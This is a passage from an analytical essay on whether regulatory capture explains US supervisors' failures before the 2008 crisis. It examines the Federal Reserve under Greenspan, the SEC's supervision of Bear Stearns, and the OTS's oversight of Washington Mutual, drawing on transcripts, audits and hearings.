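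The big derivatives dealers wanted Born stopped. Michael Greenberger, one of her senior staff, recalled that Deputy Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers phoned Born and said that 13 bankers in his office were predicting a financial crisis if she went ahead. If Greenberger remembered correctly, the call is evidence of industry pressure on the Treasury. It is weaker evidence about Greenspan, who had been making the same case for years. It is also unclear whether Born would have prevented the crash, because there were very few credit default swaps in 1998. The exemption was already law when they peaked about a decade later, covering nearly $60 trillion of debt on paper.

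### The mortgage lenders it did not examine

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted home loans with very high interest rates or fees. It also required the Fed to write rules banning unfair or deceptive practices across the mortgage lending industry. The Fed's power to examine lenders was narrower. It could send examiners into lenders that shared a parent company with a bank, such as Citigroup's CitiFinancial, but the states and the Federal Trade Commission oversaw independent lenders, which made about half of all subprime loans at the height of the boom.

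The Fed used neither power much. In January 1998 it formally adopted a policy of not routinely examining those affiliated lending companies for compliance with consumer law. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, an economist who led the Fed's work on consumer protection, privately urged Greenspan to send examiners in. Greenspan opposed this, and Gramlich told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007 that he did not press the matter. Greenspan argued that examiners would struggle to catch wrongdoing at so many small lenders, and that the dishonest ones would advertise a Fed inspection as a seal of approval. This argument has some merit for small lenders, but CitiFinancial was a large company whose parent the Fed already supervised.

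The Fed tightened its rules in 2001 by lowering the interest rate at which a loan counted as high-cost, but lenders then priced their loans just below the new threshold. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, the rules covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans. The Fed waited until July 2008 to ban lenders from making higher-priced mortgages without regard to whether borrowers could repay. Its general counsel, Scott Alvarez, told the Commission that "the mind-set was that there should be no regulation" unless the Fed had already identified a problem.

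Gramlich was worried mainly about borrowers. At the committee's June 2005 meeting, he called rising foreclosures among people with low incomes "a big problem in certain neighborhoods", but he did not connect them to the solvency of large banks. He was right that lenders were abusing people, and that was reason enough to send examiners, but he did not forecast the crisis. In his last speech, he compared the subprime market to a city with "a murder law, but no cops on the beat". A colleague read the speech out at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2007, shortly before Gramlich died.

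Lenders benefited from not being examined, but the recorded reasons for not examining them are Greenspan's own. As in Born's case, the industry and the regulator wanted the same thing, and it is hard to find a point at which one persuaded the other.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, an academic economist who was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave the clearest warning about large financial firms in August 2005. He presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Jackson Hole conference, which was largely a celebration of Greenspan's career. Rajan had meant to write about how finance had become safer.

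Rajan argued that Greenspan was wrong to count on self-interest, because the people running financial firms usually risk other people's money. A fund manager might, for example, sell insurance against an event that happens about once in 50 years. In most years he collects the premiums and earns a bonus. When the event comes, his investors take most of the loss. Such a manager will look for risks that are rare and hard to see. He is also safer copying his rivals, because he is less likely to be fired for a loss they share. If enough firms behave like this, they will hold similar hidden risks and lose money at the same time. Rajan also doubted that banks were really getting rid of their risks by selling loans, and he warned that in a bad shock banks might stop trusting one another and stop lending.

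Donald Kohn, a Fed governor and one of the two formal commentators, replied that spreading risk more widely had made financial trouble less likely to deepen an economic shock. Summers, by then president of Harvard, called the paper's premise misguided and slightly Luddite. But the other commentator, Hyun Song Shin, broadly agreed with Rajan. Shin was one of the academics who had criticised the Basel draft in 2001. The economist Alan Blinder also defended Rajan.

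Rajan did not say when a crisis would come or what would trigger it, and he called a catastrophe unlikely. Nobody could have written a rule directly from his paper. But the Fed supervised large banks and could have asked them how they paid their traders, or which risks they still carried after selling their loans. Kohn's answer was about whether risk had spread, which Rajan doubted.

### What the committee talked about

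The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. The Fed publishes transcripts of the committee's meetings after five years, so researchers can read what officials said to each other before the crisis.

Golub and colleagues used software to count terms in the transcripts from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, while subprime mortgages, credit default swaps and securities built from other mortgage securities hardly came up until 2007. A committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk about inflation, so the counts alone do not prove much. Golub and colleagues also read several meetings closely, and those readings are more interesting than the counts.

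The longest discussion of housing took place in June 2005. One Fed economist, Joshua Gallin, estimated that homes might be overpriced by up to 20 percent. Another thought rising prices had made mortgages safer by giving homeowners more equity, and a third used simulations from the Fed's economic model to play down the danger. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed said his bank supervision staff thought the housing market in parts of Florida was "an accident waiting to happen". William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property was too cheap.

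Governor Susan Bies came closest to identifying the real problem when she wanted to know where market discipline would come from as private firms packaged risky new kinds of mortgage into securities. But she also asked whether supervisors could "fault an institution for responding to a market need" if it was passing on the risk. By the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed found the staff's presentations "comforting".

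In December 2006 Bies warned again that many of these securities carried more risk than investors had noticed. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan that year, summed up the meeting by dividing the economy into a weak part, mainly housing and cars, which he put at about 15 percent, and a healthy part that made up the other 85. This division is a reasonable way to estimate how a fall in building will affect employment, but it leaves out who owns the mortgages and how much they borrowed to buy them. Those facts matter much more if the owners are banks with leverage of 25.

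Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, attribute mistakes like this to the committee's use of macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment, as its frame for making sense of events. They argue that this frame made it hard for members to connect foreclosures with mortgage securities, and those securities with the wider economy. They also found that members tended to put bad news in a positive light and treat odd facts as unimportant.

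*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, an earlier version of their work, used topic modeling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and measures how much of each text they take up. Macroeconomic topics dominated the meetings from 2000 to 2008. Members discussed housing, subprime lending and the new securities as separate subjects and did not combine them into one account, even just after Lehman Brothers failed. The day after the bankruptcy, the committee left its interest rate at 2 percent.

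Golub and colleagues partly disagree. They found few references to academic papers in the meetings, and from 1996 to 2007 nobody mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. Members argued about data and local business conditions. But a committee can depend on a model without discussing it. Before each meeting, the staff sent members a forecast called the Greenbook. When members referred to it between 2005 and 2007, they accepted it more than 60 percent of the time. The main model behind it assumed that house prices affected the economy chiefly by making consumers feel richer or poorer, so it could estimate how much less people would spend after prices fell but could not represent a bank failure. In September 2007 the Fed's research director, David Stockton, admitted that much of what was happening in the markets "doesn't even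 directly feed into our models".

The meeting routine made this worse. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so one person's worry rarely became a discussion. When Bies raised questions about the new mortgage securities in September 2005, Greenspan took the end of her turn as a natural pause and asked whether they should break for coffee. The Fed's senior bank supervision staff attended only four meetings between 1996 and 2007, two of them at the very end of 2007. As a result, the people who knew most about individual banks seldom spoke to the people discussing the economy, at least at these meetings.

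The transcripts probably make the Fed look more united than it was. Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle embarrassing disagreements before meetings, and notes that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. Members also knew that the public would one day read what they said. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that members spoke quite differently after the committee became more open in 1993. The change made them more disciplined and more inclined to conform, though the discipline seems to have mattered more.

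The correct warnings are also easy to pick out in hindsight. The legal scholar Mark Roe argues in Project Syndicate's *The Regulatory Confidence Cycle* that underestimating financial risk is the general rule, and that blaming particular officials misses this. His point is fair, but it does not explain why the Fed overlooked this particular risk while it watched inflation closely.

### Bankers or economists?

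If capture requires industry influence, it matters where the Fed's ideas came from, and much of the evidence points to universities. By the second half of the 2000s, almost two-thirds of the Fed's top officials had doctorates in economics. The Fed recruited researchers from the best graduate programs and in some cases paid them partly according to where they published. The models then in fashion gave banks little role, so an ambitious economist had little reason to study mortgage securities. Before he became chairman, Bernanke co-wrote papers arguing that central banks should target inflation and not try to correct asset prices. Golub and colleagues call the resulting attitude "post hoc interventionism", the belief that the Fed could clean up after a bubble burst. That approach seemed to have worked when technology shares collapsed in 2000 and 2001.

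Acosta and Cherrier, who studied the Fed's archives, trace the growing role of academic economics at the Fed to the decades after the Second World War. They attribute this growth to outside criticism of how the Fed made decisions and to changes within economics, and their account gives bankers no obvious part.

The evidence that bankers influenced the Fed is stronger for supervision. Greenspan's view of derivatives was close to the industry's, and he had been a director of J.P. Morgan before he joined the Fed. The study group led by J.P. Morgan's chairman had promoted the risk measures that supervisors later accepted. But personal background is an unreliable guide to officials' views. Bies had been a senior executive at a Tennessee bank, and Mark Olson had run a bank in Minnesota. Both governors said in June 2005 that they worried people in the mortgage market might not understand its risks,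 and they were more suspicious of the new mortgage business than most of the committee's economists. Wall Street also did not dominate the stories that members heard. In four of the Fed's regional reports from 2005 and 2006, Golub and colleagues counted about seven times as many contacts in ordinary businesses as in finance, although such reports are meant to cover ordinary businesses.

Greenspan also trusted self-interest long before he supervised any banks, so the industry had little need to persuade him. In 1963, he argued in the novelist Ayn Rand's newsletter that a businessman's concern for his reputation protects customers better than regulation does.

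The Fed's two blind spots probably had different sources. The rate-setting committee paid so little attention to banks because of its macroeconomics, which came mainly from universities. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry did not bring those ideas into the Fed. Supervisors did look at the banks but often left them alone, which is better explained by their trust in counterparties and in banks' own controls. Capture is more plausible here, because the industry held the same view, argued for it and profited from it. Golub and colleagues found no sign of bribery or of jobs traded for favours, but admit that public documents would hardly contain any. They find cognitive capture much more plausible but very hard to prove, since regulators and bankers can share a belief without either having taken it from the other.

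### The New York Fed examines itself

Supervisors' own accounts are the most direct evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised Citigroup and several other giant banking groups. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim worked with Christopher McCurdy and other New York Fed staff. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), they interviewed dozens of the bank's employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later published their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. Few people noticed it until 2014, when recordings by a former examiner, Carmen Segarra, drew attention to the bank.

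Beim and McCurdy listed assumptions that had turned out to be wrong, including that markets always correct themselves and that banks could be trusted to control their own risks. Examiners had to apply this theory, which was Greenspan's. Beim and McCurdy wrote that the first assumption had made supervisors reluctant to tell banks what to do. Employees also described excessive deference to the banks, which made supervisors less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor reported seeing capture "set in" within three weeks on the job.

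They found just as much deference inside the Fed. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who too often watered down findings to reach a consensus. "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you", one employee said. Such deference makes capture easier, because a bank that wins over a few managers does not need to convince the examiners under them. But it is not itself capture, since an agency can have timid staff without industry influence. Beim recommended hiring experts who were not afraid to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

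People interviewed after a disaster know how it ended, so they are more likely to remember a warning their boss ignored than the warnings that came to nothing. They may also prefer to blame the culture instead of their own judgment. By 2009 "capture" was a common accusation, partly because the economist Willem Buiter had made it against the Fed the year before, so the supervisor may have been using a newly popular word for a long-standing complaint. Beim and McCurdy had no similar interviews from 2005 and no comparison with a supervisory agency that had done better. Under a 1999 law, the Fed also had to rely heavily on other agencies when it supervised a banking group, so some of its apparent deference was compliance with that law.

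Interviews are much better evidence of how an office works. When many employees separately describe the same fear of disagreeing, the fear was probably real, and the promise of secrecy gave them less reason to flatter anyone. Their accounts also fit those from Washington. Richard Spillenkothen, who directed the Fed's bank supervision from 1991 to 2006, told the Commission that supervisors knew early, forceful action might look heavy-handed or at odds with the Fed's public support for market discipline. Neither he nor Beim's interviewees could show that bolder examiners would have found the losses in time.

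### "I have found a flaw"

On October 23, 2008, five weeks after Lehman failed, Greenspan testified before a House committee chaired by Henry Waxman. He said he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders. He also criticised the risk models that supervisors had accepted in the 1990s, because their data came mostly from two good decades. But better data would not have fixed the incentives that Rajan had described.

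Waxman read out an old statement by Greenspan in favour of free, competitive markets and asked whether this ideology had pushed him into decisions he now regretted. Greenspan answered that everyone needs an ideology to deal with reality and that what matters is whether it is accurate. "I have found a flaw", he said, adding that he did not know how significant or permanent it was. Waxman asked if he meant that his view of the world was not working. "Absolutely, precisely," Greenspan replied. He said he was shocked because for 40 years or more he had seen considerable evidence that it was working exceptionally well.

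## 2004 to 2008: the SEC and the investment banks

Greenspan had expected lenders to keep financial firms safe by monitoring them. In March 2008 Bear Stearns's lenders were monitoring it closely, and within a week they stopped lending to it. The SEC supervised Bear under a voluntary program that the firm had been admitted to in November 2005. The program relied on firms' own risk models, and Bear met the program's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed.

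Much of the evidence comes from *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that the SEC's Office of Inspector General carried out at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. The auditors hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, to read the SEC staff's memos on Bear Stearns and the data the firm had filed. They did not try to establish why the firm failed, so the audit is better evidence about the supervisors than about the collapse.

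### What the 2004 rule exchanged

Before 2004 the SEC had authority over the big investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and for the firm itself, but not over their parent companies. American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* traces this gap to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which did not require the parent companies of global investment banks to report their capital or limit their leverage.

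The gap became a problem for the firms because a European Union directive required American securities groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Those that couldn't faced restrictions in Europe, such as extra capital charges or having to set up a separate European parent company.

In 2004 the SEC offered to be that regulator. Under its Consolidated Supervised Entity program, a firm let the SEC examine its parent company and unregulated subsidiaries, and reported regularly on the whole group's finances. In return, its broker-dealer could replace the SEC's standard capital calculation with its own mathematical models, including value at risk (VaR), much as commercial banks had done for their trading risks since the 1990s. The new calculation was more favorable to the firms, and membership satisfied the Europeans. Five firms joined with the SEC as their main supervisor: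 Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The SEC got something valuable too, because a firm could take large risks in subsidiaries that the agency had no right to examine. It set three main financial tests:

| Test | Level | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the whole group | 10% of risk-weighted assets, calculated by Basel rules | Above 10% throughout |
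| Tentative net capital of the broker-dealer (its capital before deductions for market and credit risk) | At least $1 billion, with notice to the SEC below $5 billion | Above the minimum throughout |
| Cash and easily sold securities | $10 billion, but $5 billion for Bear, the smallest firm | $7.6 billion in May 2007, $21 billion in early March 2008 |

A firm could pass the first test with very high leverage. Suppose it has $100 of assets and $3 of capital, a leverage ratio of about 33. If the Basel calculation treats most of the assets as safe and counts the $100 as only $30, the capital ratio is 10 percent and the firm passes. A 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would still wipe out its capital.

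The third test was meant to ensure that a firm could survive for a year without new unsecured loans, which are not backed by collateral. It included the cautious assumption that regulators would not let the parent company take cash out of its regulated subsidiaries, but also the assumption that the firm could keep borrowing against good collateral, perhaps on worse terms. Investment banks depended heavily on such secured loans.

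### The run on Bear Stearns

In the week of March 10, 2008, rumors spread that Bear was short of cash. Its lenders then refused to renew even secured loans, including some backed by government-sponsored agency securities worth more than the loans. Bear had begun the month with about four times the liquid assets the SEC required. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the program, later told a Senate subcommittee that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized securities firm with high-quality assets (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2009).

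SEC chairman Christopher Cox and his staff said that Bear had run out of liquidity, not capital, but the auditors were less sure. The distinction is less clear than the staff suggested, because lenders are much more likely to pull their money from a firm if they doubt that its capital can cover its losses. By March 2008 investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on a recent ten-year Bear bond than on Treasury securities, up from 3.62 when Bear issued it. Bear could have reassured lenders by raising new capital from shareholders, but it raised none in 2007 or 2008, and Kyle found no sign that the SEC had pressed it to do so before March 2008.

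Bear itself had been less confident than the SEC that secured loans would remain available. In November 2006 it began arranging secured loans that lenders would be committed to providing in a crisis. Its 60-day stress test, which tracked daily cash inflows and outflows, counted existing credit lines but did not assume that secured loans would always be available. Bear planned to extend the test to a year and to count unused credit lines only if the lenders had committed to them.

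The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that Bear's approach was more realistic because a run on a firm usually takes much less than a year and secured lenders can also stop lending. The staff replied that the 60-day test was a different measure, designed for a short, acute crisis, and that no other regulator's standard had assumed lenders would refuse good collateral. That defense is partly fair, and Bear's better planning did not save the firm. But the firms the SEC supervised, unlike commercial banks, could not normally borrow from the Federal Reserve, so the SEC had more reason than other regulators to ask what would happen if secured lending stopped.

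### What the staff knew

The SEC's staff had noticed most of Bear's main weaknesses. Before admitting the firm, they knew its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew its leverage was high. Early in 2006 they believed Bear was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which suggests that the firm cared how its leverage looked to outsiders. They did not make Bear reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage.

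Bear's checks on its mortgage models were also weak. In 2006 its risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives while its business was moving further into mortgages. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which made it easier to talk to them but harder to be independent of them. The head of model checking resigned early in 2007, as subprime losses were growing, and Bear did not hire a replacement until September. According to Kyle, the firm was still reviewing its mortgage models when it collapsed. The staff replied that Bear had completed three model reviews by September 2006 and had continued to work on the mortgage models after the resignation.

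Kyle's findings on VaR are more damaging to the program's design. Traders and risk managers used different models, so the VaR figures sent to the SEC could reflect different risks from those the traders thought they were taking. He also found that Bear used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. This weakens the case for internal models, which was that a firm's own measurements were better than a regulator's crude formula.

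Besides value at risk, Bear used stress scenarios, which estimate losses from particular events. In 2005 it showed the SEC a list of proposed scenarios, most of them about home mortgages, but Kyle found no evidence that Bear used these before 2007. In spring 2006 SEC staff discussed problems at a Bear subsidiary that, in his view, involved exactly the risks behind the subprime crisis a year later. But he found no discussion in their memos of the worst case, in which house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and nobody would buy mortgage securities. Bear added a housing-led recession to its scenarios only toward the end of 2007, when it already held many mortgage assets that it could not easily sell.

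The lack of discussion in the memos is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff told the SEC Office of Inspector General that the memos were informal notes. They also said they had repeatedly discussed Bear's riskier mortgages with its risk officers, and complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with them before writing his part. The auditors replied that they had talked to the staff every week for five months and that the staff had not answered two sets of written questions. Even if the staff discussed a mortgage collapse with Bear, there is no sign that they made the firm prepare for one.

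The SEC's staff were also slow to become stricter after the losses began. In June 2007 two hedge funds managed by Bear collapsed, and Bear lent money to one of them against its mortgage securities. Bear would take the loss if those securities fell in value, so Kyle thought it should have held as much capital as if it owned them. The staff said that the loan had more than enough collateral and that Basel rules did not require Bear to deduct the full amount from its capital. Bear later took over much of the portfolio and wrote down its value.

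### Who checked the risk controls

The 2004 rule required outside auditors to report on each firm's risk controls. After the commissioners approved the rule, the staff let the firms' internal auditors do this instead. The inspector general's auditors found that the staff had no explicit authority to make the change. They also questioned whether the change was wise, because a federal board regulates outside auditors and they were used partly for their independence.

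The staff disputed both points and said they made the change because the outside auditors, worried about being sued, would agree only to a narrow check of listed procedures. The staff thought an internal audit would cover more and would judge whether the controls were adequate. They may have been right about the narrow check, but the program already relied on the firms' models to measure risk, and now it also relied on the firms' employees to check the risk controls.

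The SEC also approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished examining them. Inspectors had found that Bear was not keeping the working papers of its internal audits. The staff agreed that Bear had to fix this before joining, and Bear promised to, but according to the SEC Office of Inspector General nobody checked that it had. The staff said they did check later. The staff also never spoke to the directors or top executives of any of the five firms about how much risk they were willing to take.

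### Did the 2004 rule let leverage jump from 12 to over 30?

The SEC had never capped the leverage of the investment bank groups at 12, so the 2004 rule could not have removed such a cap. Critics often say that it did, and that leverage rose above 30 as a result. Bear's leverage was about 33 shortly before it collapsed.

This story mixes up two ratios. The old SEC rule applied to the broker-dealer and was based on its net capital, a strict measure that counts mainly what the firm could quickly turn into cash. Bear's figure of 33 is the whole group's total assets divided by shareholders' equity.

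The old rule let broker-dealers choose between two tests instead of setting a single debt limit. A broker-dealer could keep its debts below 15 times its net capital, or hold net capital of at least 2 percent of certain items, mainly money its customers owed it. If customers owed a firm $10 billion, for instance, the second test required $200 million of net capital, however much the firm had borrowed for other purposes. When calculating its net capital, the firm also had to make deductions for the risk of the securities it owned, which indirectly limited how many it could hold. The staff said the broker-dealers in the program, like most other large ones, had used the second test before 2004.

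In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the program, blamed the losses at the big broker-dealers on too little capital and too few limits on debt. The staff's reply to the audit rejected his account of a limit of 12, and Sirri made the same correction in an April 2009 speech to the National Economists Club. *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also casts doubt on the story. Three of the four investment banks it examined had leverage of at least 28 at the end of 1998, higher than at the end of 2006. The economist Andrew Lo retold the correction in a 2012 review of 21 books about the crisis, partly to show how easily even experts accept a plausible story.

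The inspector general's auditors came close to the same mistake. They listed both old tests, noted that the new program had no leverage limit, and wrote that "as a result" Bear was highly leveraged. That does not follow, because the old rule had not limited the group's leverage either.

It is fair to criticize the SEC for not adding a leverage limit in 2004, when it gained access to the parent companies. The staff argued that leverage is a crude measure because it counts a dollar of Treasury bonds the same as a dollar of risky foreign shares. They also said a limit encourages firms to hide risks in derivatives and off-balance-sheet companies, as some commercial banks had done. These are good reasons not to rely on a leverage limit alone. But commercial banks had one alongside their other requirements. Their capital had to be at least 3 or 4 percent of total assets, which allows leverage of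 roughly 33 to 1 or 25 to 1. Bear would have barely met the looser limit and failed the stricter one.

### Cox's reply

Cox welcomed the audit, supported all 26 of its recommendations, and ended the program the day after the audit was published. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the program's authority had been weakened because firms could leave whenever they liked. He told the auditors that the SEC had no explicit legal power to make the parent companies report their capital, keep enough liquid assets or limit their leverage. By the time the program ended, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the only two of the five firms that had neither failed nor found a buyer, were moving to the Federal Reserve's supervision.

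His staff, however, told the SEC Office of Inspector General that they had always believed they could order a firm to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. They also said that the 10 percent capital ratio was not strictly a requirement, since a firm that fell below it had to notify the SEC but had not necessarily broken a rule. The two accounts could both be true if the SEC had the power to demand more capital but no clear law to back it up when a firm refused.

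The threat to leave was probably weaker than Cox implied. A firm that left would have lost its favorable capital treatment and needed another group supervisor to satisfy the Europeans. After Bear collapsed, the SEC got the remaining firms to hold more liquid assets and worked with them to borrow for longer terms, all without a new law. The firms were frightened by then and more willing to cooperate, so the SEC might have achieved less in 2006. But the audit records no serious attempt to make Bear hold fewer mortgages, so the SEC cannot blame Bear's right to refuse.

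### Shared belief or too few people?

A shortage of staff and poor organization are enough to explain some of the failures. The program had about 25 people, and a team of three monitored each of these enormous firms. Its inspection office had seven people and no head. In March 2007 Cox began moving inspections of the parent companies to the division that ran the program, and 18 months later that division had not completed any. After the move, neither office followed up on all the problems inspectors had already found, partly because each thought the other was responsible. The staff kept track of problems in emails and monthly memos. A separate SEC division took seven and a half months to ask Bear about the subprime mortgages in its 2006 annual report, and it was still reviewing the answer when the firm collapsed.

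SEC staff had already noticed the problem with Bear's purchases of mortgage securities, so a shortage of staff does not explain why the SEC let them continue. The staff said their role was to check that Bear measured and controlled its risks properly, not to dictate its business strategy. They defended Bear's scenarios as consistent with industry practice, and said that virtually the entire banking sector had failed to foresee how far the housing market would fall. This defense is the best evidence of shared belief. Supervisors who judge a firm by what its rivals do will probably miss any risk that all the firms are taking.

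The staff did not trust the models completely. They said they had made firms add fixed deductions to the capital charges from their VaR models, and that these additions were several times the original charges. The SEC also had its own reasons to follow Basel. It wanted the program to resemble the Federal Reserve's supervision of commercial banks, and before the crisis people in the industry worried that American regulators demanded more capital than foreign ones. The SEC Office of Inspector General cites a McKinsey report on New York's competitiveness as evidence of that concern, but does not show that the concern changed the staff's decisions.

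The liquidity test does not fit a simple account of cultural capture, because Bear was more worried than the SEC that secured loans could disappear. The SEC staff's confidence in those loans was closer to international standards and other supervisors' assumptions. The industry had helped shape the Basel rules on internal models in the 1990s, so its influence may have reached the SEC indirectly. The audit offers little evidence about this, because the auditors examined how the staff ran the program, not who had persuaded the SEC to design it that way.

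## 2003 to 2008: the OTS and Washington Mutual

Congress funded the SEC, so the agency gained nothing financially by being lenient with Bear Stearns. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) got its money from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised. From 2005 to 2008 one of them, Washington Mutual of Seattle, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's budget, or more than $30 million a year. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion of assets, roughly a quarter of the total the OTS supervised, and its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

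*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' record of a hearing that April, contains many of the OTS's internal emails about the bank. They show what officials wrote at the time, but the subcommittee chose them to support a case against the agency. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC also jointly evaluated the OTS's supervision of the bank. Thorson presented the Treasury's findings in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010), and Jon Rymer presented the FDIC's.

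### A loan that grows

In 2005 Washington Mutual shifted from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages toward riskier, more profitable loans. In 2006 it estimated that its margin on an option adjustable-rate mortgage (option ARM) was more than eight times its margin on a government-backed loan. The OTS knew about this strategy and had told the bank to get its board's approval for it in January 2005.

An option ARM let the borrower choose each month whether to pay interest and some principal, interest alone, or a smaller minimum payment. The bank based the minimum on a very low introductory rate that might last only a month. Suppose someone borrows $400,000 over 30 years, at 1 percent for the first month and 7 percent after that. The minimum payment is $1,287 a month, but after the first month the interest is about $2,330. If the borrower keeps paying the minimum, the bank adds the unpaid interest, about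 $1,040 a month, to the loan and charges interest on that too.

| | Amount owed | Monthly payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | $400,000 | $1,287 |
| After one year | $411,000 | $1,287 |
| After three years | $439,000 | $1,287 |
| After five years | $472,000 | $3,340 |

After five years, or sometimes sooner, the bank recalculated the payment so that the borrower would repay the larger debt over the remaining term. In this example, the payment rises by more than $2,000 a month. A borrower who can't pay it can sell the house or refinance, as long as house prices have held up. But if the house has lost 10 percent of its value, it is worth $450,000 and the borrower owes $472,000. FDIC staff noted in July 2005 that 70 percent of option ARM customers made only the minimum payment.

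On a stated-income loan, the borrower wrote down an income without having to document it. Someone who claimed to earn $150,000 but earned $60,000 might get the loan above, and would then owe $40,000 a year. About 73 percent of Washington Mutual's option ARMs and 90 percent of its home equity loans were stated-income loans. OTS officials told the senators that lenders were supposed to check whether the income was plausible for the borrower's job. One examiner, however, had found files containing the borrower's tax form with the income blacked out.

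### Five years of the same criticism

OTS examiners criticized Washington Mutual's underwriting, its process for deciding who should get a loan, every year from 2003. They still gave the bank an overall CAMELS rating of 2, meaning fundamentally sound, until 2008.

| Year | What OTS examiners reported | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Home loan underwriting less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2004 | Still less than satisfactory, partly because of a sales culture built on market share | 2 |
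| 2005 | Too many loans that broke the bank's own rules | 2 |
| 2006 | Some improvement, but too many errors at Long Beach, its subprime lender | 2 |
| 2007 | Subprime underwriting still less than satisfactory | 2 |
| 2008 | Poor underwriting had made large losses worse | 3 in February, 4 in September |

In 2005 the examiners warned that the flaws, "if left unchecked, could erode the credit quality of the portfolio", and that good market conditions might be hiding the risk. That September Lawrence Carter, the examiner in charge, told his superiors it was hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" the bank because it had not lost much money. Examiners later gave Thorson's staff the same explanation. This reasoning contradicted the OTS's own guidance, under which profits and low recent losses were not enough to excuse a high exposure to credit risk. Rymer could see why examiners found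 it hard to lower the grade for asset quality while borrowers were still paying. But he saw no such excuse for the management grade, since the managers had not built the controls the bank would need when loans went bad.

The bank usually responded to OTS criticism by promising to fix the problem. In 2004 the OTS told it to pay loan staff for the quality of their loans, and dropped the matter when the bank designed a new pay plan. A year later, examiners found that the bank had not implemented the plan as designed. In 2008, bank staff investigating fraud at one of its most productive loan offices still blamed pay that rewarded speed over quality.

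The OTS treated Long Beach similarly. In February 2005, 12 percent of the loans behind Long Beach's securities were delinquent, the worst rate in the industry. In June, OTS staff wrote that Long Beach should fix all its problems before Washington Mutual moved it from the parent company into the bank. In January 2006, Carter wrote that the OTS seemed to "have to rely on our relationship" with the bank to get this done, and in March Washington Mutual went ahead with the move. By June, examiners were finding the same kinds of problems. Carter did not think the OTS could simply tell the bank, "You made a commitment and haven't kept it", because the bank had made some progress.

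Between 2003 and 2007 the OTS made 545 findings about Washington Mutual. It tracked the bank's responses in the bank's own computer system, which it did with no other thrift. Thorson checked eight status reports from that system and found an examiner's signature on three.

### The 2006 mortgage guidance

In 2006 the federal banking agencies negotiated joint guidance on option ARMs and other unusual mortgages. Lenders would have to consider whether a borrower could afford the full payment, which was $3,340 rather than $1,287 in the example above. In March an OTS official was already nervous about putting "disproportionate pressure" on lenders to raise their introductory rates. In July OTS staff discussed "going on the offensive" against the OCC, which favoured a different approach. In August an official who was trying to get Washington Mutual's latest figures wrote that the proposal would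 hit a "huge product" for the bank. The official thought the OTS understood these loans better than any other regulator, and would not have minded if the agency had to act on its own.

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the OTS argued its case with data from Washington Mutual showing that the bank would lose business. An agency should find out what a rule will cost, and the largest lender affected is an obvious source. But lost business harms the public only if the loans were worth making. To judge that, the OTS needed to know how many borrowers would default when house prices stopped rising, but Washington Mutual had no realistic data on this.

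The agencies issued the guidance in October 2006. It was not legally binding, but the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve expected banks to follow it at once. According to Washington Mutual's notes of a meeting that month, the OTS considered the guidance flexible because it mostly used "should" instead of "must". The bank worked out that full compliance would cut its loan volume by a third, and its chief risk officer favoured waiting until regulators or public relations forced it to act. The OTS gave its thrifts about a year to comply. By the time it made the guidance effective, investors had stopped buying subprime loans and the bank's lending had fallen.

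Of the events in this case, this episode comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The bank wanted a weaker standard, supplied evidence against a stronger one, and benefited from the delay. But OTS officials had doubts about the stronger standard months before they sought the August figures, so they may have used the data to support a view they already held.

### Dissent inside the OTS

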